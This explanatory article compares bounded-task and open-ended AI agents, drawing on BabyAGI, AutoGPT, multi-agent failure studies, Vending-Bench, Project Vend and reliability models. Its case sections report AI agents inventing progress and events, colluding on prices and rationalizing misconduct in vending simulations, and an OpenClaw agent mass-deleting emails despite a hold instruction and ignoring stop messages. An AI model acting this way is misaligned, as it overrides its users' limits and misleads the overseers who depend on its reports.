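# Bounded-task agents and open-ended autonomous agents: the trade-offs

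## What distinguishes a bounded-task agent from an open-ended one

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, and uses the result to choose the next one. A bounded-task agent has a defined task, a test for when that task is complete, and limited tools, steps and permissions. An open-ended agent has a broad goal, sets its own sub-tasks and decides when to stop. Developers and researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have often preferred bounded-task agents because they find them easier to check and their mistakes easier to contain. However, these agents are a poor fit for the large amount of valuable work that has no clear definition or obvious end.

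The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement to the 1970s and compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Software that follows a fixed list of steps could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so a comparison of bounded and open-ended agents needs a definition broad enough to include both.

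### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot is the simplest use of a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to what it receives. The model answers each message a person types, then does nothing until the next one. It can write an email, for example, but has no way to send it.

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that let it search the web, look up a record, execute code or send a message. The model writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software, called the scaffold or harness, reads the request and runs the tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a harness and gives the harness six jobs. It collects observations from outside, selects what the model sees, runs the cycle of steps, executes actions, stores progress,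 and checks or blocks what the model proposes. The last job matters a great deal for bounding an agent, because a model's request to delete a file, for example, has no effect unless the harness carries it out.

An agent works in a repeated cycle called the agent loop. Suppose a clinic's agent is preparing a request for an insurer's approval. The model outputs a call to retrieve the patient's policy. The scaffold confirms that the agent may see it, fetches it, and adds it to the model's input. The model then outputs a call for the doctor's notes, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends the run. According to Guo and colleagues, this feedback separates an agent from a single model call or a fixed script, neither of which changes course in response to results.

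At each step, the model can only consider what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The full history of a short job fits, but on a long job the scaffold must drop or summarize earlier material, and the model can't use any omitted detail unless it is added back.

### Five differences behind "narrow" and "general"

Agents differ in the range of tasks they handle, whether their goals have an end point, who decides the next step, how long they run before a person checks on them, and what they may change. People often sort agents into "narrow" and "general", but those labels don't separate these differences.

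*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in live or pilot use. One team had built a bounded-task agent to help clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. By contrast, consider a hypothetical open-ended agent whose owner has told it to "grow my business", the sort of instruction that AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, invited people to try.

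**Breadth of tasks.** The insurance agent does one kind of paperwork, while the business agent might research competitors one day and rewrite the website the next. Most people mean breadth when they call a system "general", but breadth is a poor guide to how independently a system works. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from zero to five on several properties. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, since it drives by itself but does nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality.

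**One difference is whether the goal has an end point.** An approval request is finished when the file is complete, which a nurse can check. It may take longer to learn whether the file was any good; the team told Pan and colleagues that feedback comes late, through financial losses or delayed approvals. Growing a business has no end point. The instruction also doesn't specify whether revenue, profit or headcount should grow, so somebody has to decide. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the top grade of their goal scale for agents that can interpret underspecified objectives like this one and generate goals of their own without limit. A narrow task can also lack an end point, such as checking every few minutes whether a server is still running.

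Bounded-task and open-ended agents can differ in who decides the next step. The insurance agent's developers fixed the sequence, so its model has discretion only within each step. Developers call this a workflow. The business agent's model has to decide whether to begin with prices or advertising, and what to do after that. But not every bounded-task agent is a workflow. A programming agent told to fix one bug may choose which files to open and which edits to try, but it still has a defined task and a test for completion.

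**The two kinds of agent differ in how long they run before a person checks their work.** The insurance team has a second model score the agent's confidence in each response, and human experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The owner of the business agent might check in once a week. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median time it worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it alongside the models' abilities.

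The two kinds of agent differ in what they are allowed to change. An agent can prepare an approval request with permission only to read records and write a draft, while growing a business seems to require permission to spend money, email customers and change prices. How far a person can undo an action matters as much as its size. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where an engineer can restore the old version, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. Irreversible actions seem to have been rare in early 2026. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million tool requests sampled from its customers' systems, and 0.8% were classified as irreversible, typically an email to a customer. The model had no information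 about safeguards that customers had further downstream.

### Limiting the task without limiting the model

The two example agents could run on the same model. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used proprietary frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems on sale, and 16 put their models inside structured workflows. The model in an insurance agent of this kind may be able to plan an advertising campaign, but the scaffold never prompts it to do so and gives it no tool for running one.

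Zheng and colleagues build their framework on this separation, rating an agent once for what it can do and again for what the organization allows it to do. The first rating caps the second, which also depends on risk, on whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and on who will answer for mistakes. At the lowest level of permission, an agent carries out bounded tasks when a person calls on it. At the fourth of five levels, it pursues open-ended workflows toward a goal that people have set, without needing approval for each step. The framework is modeled on ordinary employment, where someone fully able to do a job may still need a signature before doing it. ExxonMobil applied the scheme to an internal data-engineering agent, rated its capability as high, and deliberately held it to a lower level of permission.

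If an agent's limits are set by its scaffold and permissions, a developer can loosen them by changing some settings, without retraining or replacing the model. An agent that was safe because it could only write drafts loses that protection when someone lets it send them. The separation between a model and its limits also matters for longer-term safety proposals, including researcher Eric Drexler's argument for building very capable AI as a collection of bounded services.

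### Levels of autonomy, and the trouble with a single scale

Several groups have tried to rank agents on a single scale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the AI company Hugging Face, distinguishes five levels by how much of a program's execution the model controls.

| Level | What the model determines | Who is in control |
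|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow; the program just displays its output | People |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | People set how functions work; the system sets when they run |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | People set what the functions do; the system sets how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | People set which functions exist; the system sets which to use, when and how |
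| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The system |

The insurance agent is at roughly the third level, since its developers decided the order of work, while the business agent needs at least the fourth.

Mitchell and colleagues reached the position in their title by examining what happens to 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, as an agent moves up the levels. For some, including efficiency and assistance, benefits and risks grow together. For privacy, safety and security, they found that the risk grows. In the case of security, developers control which code an agent can reach at the first four levels, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outside parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create a security hole that no developer foresaw. Overall, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise as the user cedes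 control. They favor semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, and find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people caught the error by checking other warning systems.

The paper's argument about where harm could come from is based on research literature, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and it includes no measured rate of harm at any level. The paper also presents the opposing view, that fully autonomous systems might offset human error or help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but argues that even a system that powerful should leave people some control.

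A more basic objection predates language-model agents. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other, in which case no single level describes it. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than they were allowed to, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have cost too much. The opposite mismatch, a machine running freely in a situation beyond its abilities, is the dangerous one. Bradshaw and colleagues also report that a task force of the US Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon the debate over levels. One reason was that a mission consists of many simultaneous functions, each with its own division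 of labor between person and machine. The insurance agent's work is divided in the same way, with routine answers going through and doubtful ones going to an expert.

Current agents show the same mismatch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs in the background all day with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator. The agent is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing. The paper's levels describe only the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can do little beyond an emergency stop, and the paper treats the choice of role as a design decision. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues) likewise scores impact and oversight separately.

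An Anthropic model rated real tool requests for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether systems were still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These ratings suggest that risk does not simply rise with autonomy, although they are a model's estimates of single actions and miss any harm that builds up over a sequence.

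A narrower version of the claim made by Mitchell and colleagues holds. If the agent, task and tools stay the same, removing the person who checks the work doesn't improve the agent, and it removes one chance to catch errors. Across different tasks, an agent's level is a much weaker guide to its risk. The top level is also less clear than it looks. Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, yet by default it asks the user to approve each action. The paper's fuller definition of a fully autonomous agent adds that it can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Most of the danger lies in that condition, which concerns what the agent is permitted to do.

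### Capability and reliability

One more distinction cuts across all of these. Capability is what an agent can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent does it, and how bad its failures are. Pan and colleagues borrow an engineering definition of reliability, the probability of operating without failure for a given period in a given environment. Suppose two agents each prepare 100 insurance requests, and then prepare the same 100 again:

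- Agent A gets 90 right each time, but a different ten go wrong on each run, without any warning.
- Agent B gets 90 right each time, and the same ten go wrong on each run, with a flag for the nurse.

The two agents have the same average capability on this task. A clinic could start using agent B right away by giving the flagged files to a nurse, but with agent A, someone would have to check all 100 files.

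## How self-directed agent loops work and how they fail

In spring 2023, two free programs, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, gave many people their first look at an open-ended agent. Each program ran a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, in a loop and had it write its own to-do list. Both programs often failed, and most of their failures can each be traced to a specific part of the loop. Developers still use many of those parts.

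### BabyAGI's task list

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm, built BabyAGI after noticing people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder". He told Fortune (2023) that he first wanted GPT-4 to run a whole company, and later realized that his program worked better as an agent for carrying out tasks.

The program keeps an objective, a list of tasks and a store of past results. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe the standard version as a Python script with a vector database, which finds stored text by similarity of meaning. In outline, the loop is:

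```
tasks = ["Write a task list"]
repeat:
    task      = remove the first item from tasks
    context   = find related past results in the database
    result    = ask the model to do the task, given objective and context
    save the result to the database
    new_tasks = ask the model for new tasks, given objective, result and tasks
    tasks     = ask the model to reorder tasks + new_tasks
```

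Each round makes three calls to the model, each with a different prompt. KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) calls these the execution, creation and prioritization agents. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, kept this division in its own version.

Suppose the objective is to find new customers for a bakery. The model carries out the task "list local cafés" and names a dozen. Given that result, the creation prompt returns three more tasks: research each café, write a sales email and work out a wholesale price. The prioritization prompt moves the pricing task to the top of the list, and the loop starts again. In Nakajima's original script, the model could only produce text, so it could write the sales email but had no tool for sending it.

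### AutoGPT's commands

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT has no separate task list. The model chooses one command at a time, such as searching the web, reading a page, saving a file or running code:

```
repeat:
    context = goals + available commands + recent messages + related memories
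    reply   = ask the model for reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and one command
    ask the user to approve the command (skip this in continuous mode)
    if the command is "task complete": stop
    result  = run the command
    save the reply and the result to memory
```

This was an advance on BabyAGI because a command can return information from outside the model. If a web page fails to load, the error message goes into the next prompt and the model can try something else. But the plan is only text. The model writes a new one at every step, and no other part of the program compares it with the previous plan or with what has happened since.

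### Where the failures came from

AutoGPT became known for repeating itself, and developers blamed its memory. The standard version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which had to include the goals, commands and recent history. Suppose that at step 10 the agent tries a website that blocks it. By step 30, that attempt may have dropped out of the context. The model then receives the same goals and commands with no record of the failure, and is likely to try the website again. The memory database only partly helped, because a search for similar text won't necessarily find the entry that records the failure. BabyAGI had a related weakness. Its task-creation prompt included pending tasks but not finished ones, so the model could easily propose a finished task again.

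BabyAGI's task list also tended to grow. If each completed task produces three new ones, the list gains two tasks per round, and a run that starts with one task has 41 waiting after 20 rounds. The list shrinks only if the model adds, on average, fewer than one task for each one it completes. But the creation prompt included a request for new tasks every time, and the prioritization prompt included an instruction not to remove any.

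The same design let the agent drift away from its objective. Both programs repeated the user's goal in their prompts, but BabyAGI based each new task on the latest result. Working out a wholesale price could lead to a task about flour prices, and then to one about grain markets. Each task follows reasonably from the one before, but none of them gets the bakery a customer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also blamed the limited context window, which he thought could make AutoGPT "go off the rails".

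A more damaging problem was that the model could invent progress. A person reading a chatbot's false answer can object, but a self-directed loop saves the answer and uses it as context for the next step. If BabyAGI's list included "contact ten cafés", the model might report ten conversations that never took place. Given that result and the creation prompt, it might naturally add a task to follow up with the interested cafés. AutoGPT was less exposed when a command returned real data, but it also saved the model's own reasoning to memory. Even a small chance of such an error at each step adds up over a long run.

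Neither BabyAGI nor AutoGPT had an independent test for when to stop. BabyAGI ran until its user stopped it. AutoGPT could stop itself with a command declaring the task complete, but the model alone decided when to issue that command. The agent could finish early with a wrong answer or keep working on a report that was already good enough. When Wired reporter Will Knight asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one.

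All of this cost money, because the scaffold sent the goals, commands and history to the model again at every step. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Consider a run of 50 steps, with 8,000 tokens per step, 80% of them input. It uses 320,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens:

320 × $0.03 + 80 × $0.06 = $9.60 + $4.80 = $14.40

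Each step costs about 29 cents whether or not it achieves anything, so an agent that repeats itself for 20 steps wastes $5.76.

### The same failures in teams of agents

By 2025, developers were building teams of agents, in which one might write code and another review it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven such frameworks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%.

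To learn why, human experts read 150 traces, which are complete logs of an agent system's runs, and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. Experts who labeled traces separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team then had a language model apply the list to 1,642 traces. Seven of the 14 kinds closely resemble the failures of 2023:

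| Failure in the 2023 programs | Closest kind in the 2025 list | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| Lost memory of attempts | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| Drift from the goal | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| Failure to stop | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Stopping too early | Premature termination | 6.2% |
| Unchecked results | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
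| Unchecked results | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Together these make up about 62% of the failures. The match is loose, since teams can fail in ways that a single agent can't, but two years of better models had clearly not removed the old problems. The figures also cast some doubt on the usual explanation for repetition, because agents repeated steps more than five times as often as they lost the conversation history. A longer memory would probably prevent only some of the repetition.

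The scaffold caused some of the failures. Cemri and colleagues redesigned ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, while keeping the same model. One set of changes raised its success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and another raised it by 15.6. These gains were useful but did not make the framework dependable.

Changing how agents share information can remove one failure and introduce another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent keeps its context private. It lists no counterpart to step repetition or loss of conversation history, failures it attributes to agents sharing a process. But it does list new failures, such as agents never discovering that a teammate has the ability they need.

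Runaway loops also occur in live products. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalog of 63 incidents in deployed agents, including endless retries and exhausted budgets. The catalog confirms that the problem persists, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

### Running a simulated vending machine

A single agent working for a long time is a cleaner test of the loop itself. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent emails suppliers, sets prices and directs a second agent that stocks the machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each task is easy, and the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing them all for months of simulated time.

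The scaffold is a simple loop, much like AutoGPT's. At each step the model receives the last 30,000 tokens of history, and it can keep notes in three kinds of database. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, which would have cost at least $750 at GPT-4's 2023 prices. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, for five hours.

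| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the one human participant, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run it tracked daily sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the participant never noticed. So the model could do the job well, but not reliably. Because only one person did the task, and only once, we can't tell how much people vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they tried.

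Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived that morning, when they might come later in the day. The stocking agent then reported that it had nothing to stock. A person would probably have checked again that evening, but the models went off on tangents. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. An o3-mini agent began typing its tools' names as ordinary text instead of calling them, and could do nothing for about 1,300 messages.

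Much as in BabyAGI, a false statement entered the history and later steps built on it. When the Sonnet agent wrote that it would take no further action, the scaffold prolonged the failure by sending a standard message to continue the mission, which it was still sending more than 600 messages later. Continuing the run sometimes helped an agent recover. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up, produced hundreds of useless replies, then noticed the date on a delivery email and began selling again.

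Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the models failed because their context had filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. This is good evidence that growing input wasn't the whole cause. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because a full context drops its oldest messages, and an agent might not need one of them until weeks later.

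Newer models stay coherent for longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in that year. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a variant in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, at $11,182. Competition lowers what one machine can earn, so the $63,000 estimate is only a rough guide to how much the models could improve.

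The competing agents could email one another, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes misconduct that Claude Fable 5 rationalized in writing, and recalls deceptive behavior by several earlier Claude models. An agent that can pursue profit for a simulated year without losing track can also pursue it by means its owner would forbid, and the final balance doesn't show whether it did. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, argues more broadly that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

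### Running a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tried the same kind of work with real customers. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window, Claudius also had tools for keeping notes.

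The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After one employee requested a tungsten cube, others did too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It also repeated mistakes despite having notes. When an employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a discount even though they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

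On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never happened, in which someone explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that, Claudius went back to normal. Anthropic could not fully explain what set off the episode or what ended it. The notes show how a loop can store an invented event alongside real ones, although this invention happened to help.

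Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. It rarely had a losing week, even as it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but it had also rebuilt much of the scaffold. An inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could compare suppliers in a web browser, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also prompted it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, and counted this among the most effective changes.

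Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared so many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

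Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the experiment shows that an agent with a fairly open-ended goal can improve a lot when its developers add procedures and limits. Claudius still couldn't pay for a purchase without going through a person, and Anthropic says the agents needed a great deal of human help, some of it to get them out of awkward situations with customers.

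### OpenClaw and a lost instruction

OpenClaw brought self-directed agents back to a mass audience. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. It is free, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. Users can connect it to their email, calendar and files, so its mistakes have more serious consequences than AutoGPT's usually did.

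In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a mistake of this kind in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. She had told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the scaffold summarizes earlier history, and Yue wrote that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails in bulk, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She sent it four messages in three minutes, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW", and then ran to the computer to stop it herself.

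Other records of the event add little independent evidence. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, refers to hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that Yue reported an attempt to delete them. Yue was unsure of part of the explanation. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to another user that she might have missed something.

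Compaction is a plausible reason for the first deletions, since a summary can easily leave out one sentence. But it doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. Perhaps the scaffold didn't pass them to the model until the current run of commands had finished, though this isn't clear from her posts. The only safeguard against the deletions was a sentence in the agent's context. If the agent had lacked permission to delete emails, losing that sentence would have mattered much less.

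### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The most important change was probably in training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text and to respond well in conversation. Developers have since trained models on tasks with many steps, using reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that lead to success more likely. A model trained this way has practice using tools and recovering from failed commands. But the results depend on how well developers define success. Andon Labs attributes the misconduct in its vending tests to training environments that reward bad behavior.

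Context windows have also grown, from about 8,000 tokens for the standard GPT-4 to between 100,000 and 2 million for the models in Vending-Bench by early 2025. An agent is now less likely to lose the early history of a long job, but it won't necessarily use the extra text well. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of memory, the agents with more memory did worse.

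External notes help with whatever still doesn't fit in the context window, if the agent reads them. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long summaries of each day's business but never retrieved any of them. Claudius's improved inventory system avoided this problem by displaying each item's cost automatically. OpenClaw has a notes file that survives compaction, according to 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, so an instruction saved there would have had a better chance of lasting.

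The last change, feedback from tests, addresses invented progress most directly. A programming agent can run a project's tests after each edit, and a failed test exposes a false report of success before the next step builds on it. A program can also check the results of many tasks in ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

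Running a shop provides much weaker feedback. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost, but customers were satisfied and money was coming in, so the sales looked successful until someone compared the prices with the costs.

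## How errors accumulate over a long task

A mistake that hardly matters in a short task can ruin a long one, because more later work depends on it. A long task also gives an agent more chances to make mistakes. In the simplest estimate, an agent that gets each step right with probability p has a p^n chance of getting all n steps right. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

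The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps before overall success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 |

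Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its test score, but lets it complete ten times as many steps, on average, before making an error. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make AI progress look slower than it is.

The formula is correct only if the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and any error ruins the task, with no chance of repair. These conditions often fail. A programming agent that mistypes a variable name will usually see an error message when it runs the code and can then fix the name, so p^n underestimates its chance of success. The estimate can also be too high, if an agent's error rate rises as the task goes on.

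### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

Most real tasks have no fixed number of steps. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the agent itself might take much less or much more time.

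Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR gives people and AI agents the same instructions, and a program scores the results. About four software engineers usually attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's figure. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

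ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls more steeply with each doubling of task length. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software. It estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Newer models have longer horizons, but five hours is convenient for working out what a horizon implies.

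A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks are for AI and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### A constant chance of failure

For an agent with a five-hour horizon, the chance of completing a ten-minute or week-long task depends on the hazard rate. This is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far.

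Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

If an agent has the same chance p of getting through each minute of a task, measured by how long the work would take a human, its chance of completing an n-minute task is p^n. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Higher reliability requires shorter tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from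 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

Ord thought this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer number to estimate. If it was right, tasks probably consisted of many parts that all had to succeed, and agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The second length is about a quarter of the first. Ord's formula predicts a third, but the data were noisy enough to allow for the difference.

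A constant hazard rate did not fit the human results as well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability into one curve could produce the same pattern.

### A falling chance of failure

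In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 or somewhat higher for AI models and about 0.37 for people.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted on February 4 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, which indicates that the hazard rate falls during a task. A better fit alone would not have settled the question, since a formula with an extra number to adjust never fits worse.

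The table applies three curves to an agent with a five-hour horizon. The logistic column assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 4 min 21 s | 16 s | 3 min 2 s |
| 90% horizon | 46 min | 13 min | 33 min |
| Success at 5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
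| Success at 10 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success at 40 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

An agent whose hazard rate falls during a task does better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard rate. At eight times its horizon, the agent succeeds on about one task in 11 under the Weibull curve, but only one in 256 under a constant hazard rate. The longest task it can do with 99% reliability is 16 seconds under the Weibull curve, compared with about four minutes under a constant hazard rate.

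The ends of these curves are implausible if taken literally. With k at 0.37, the figure for people, a person with a five-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to a fifth of a second, which is too short to read the instructions.

### Why the data can't settle the extremes

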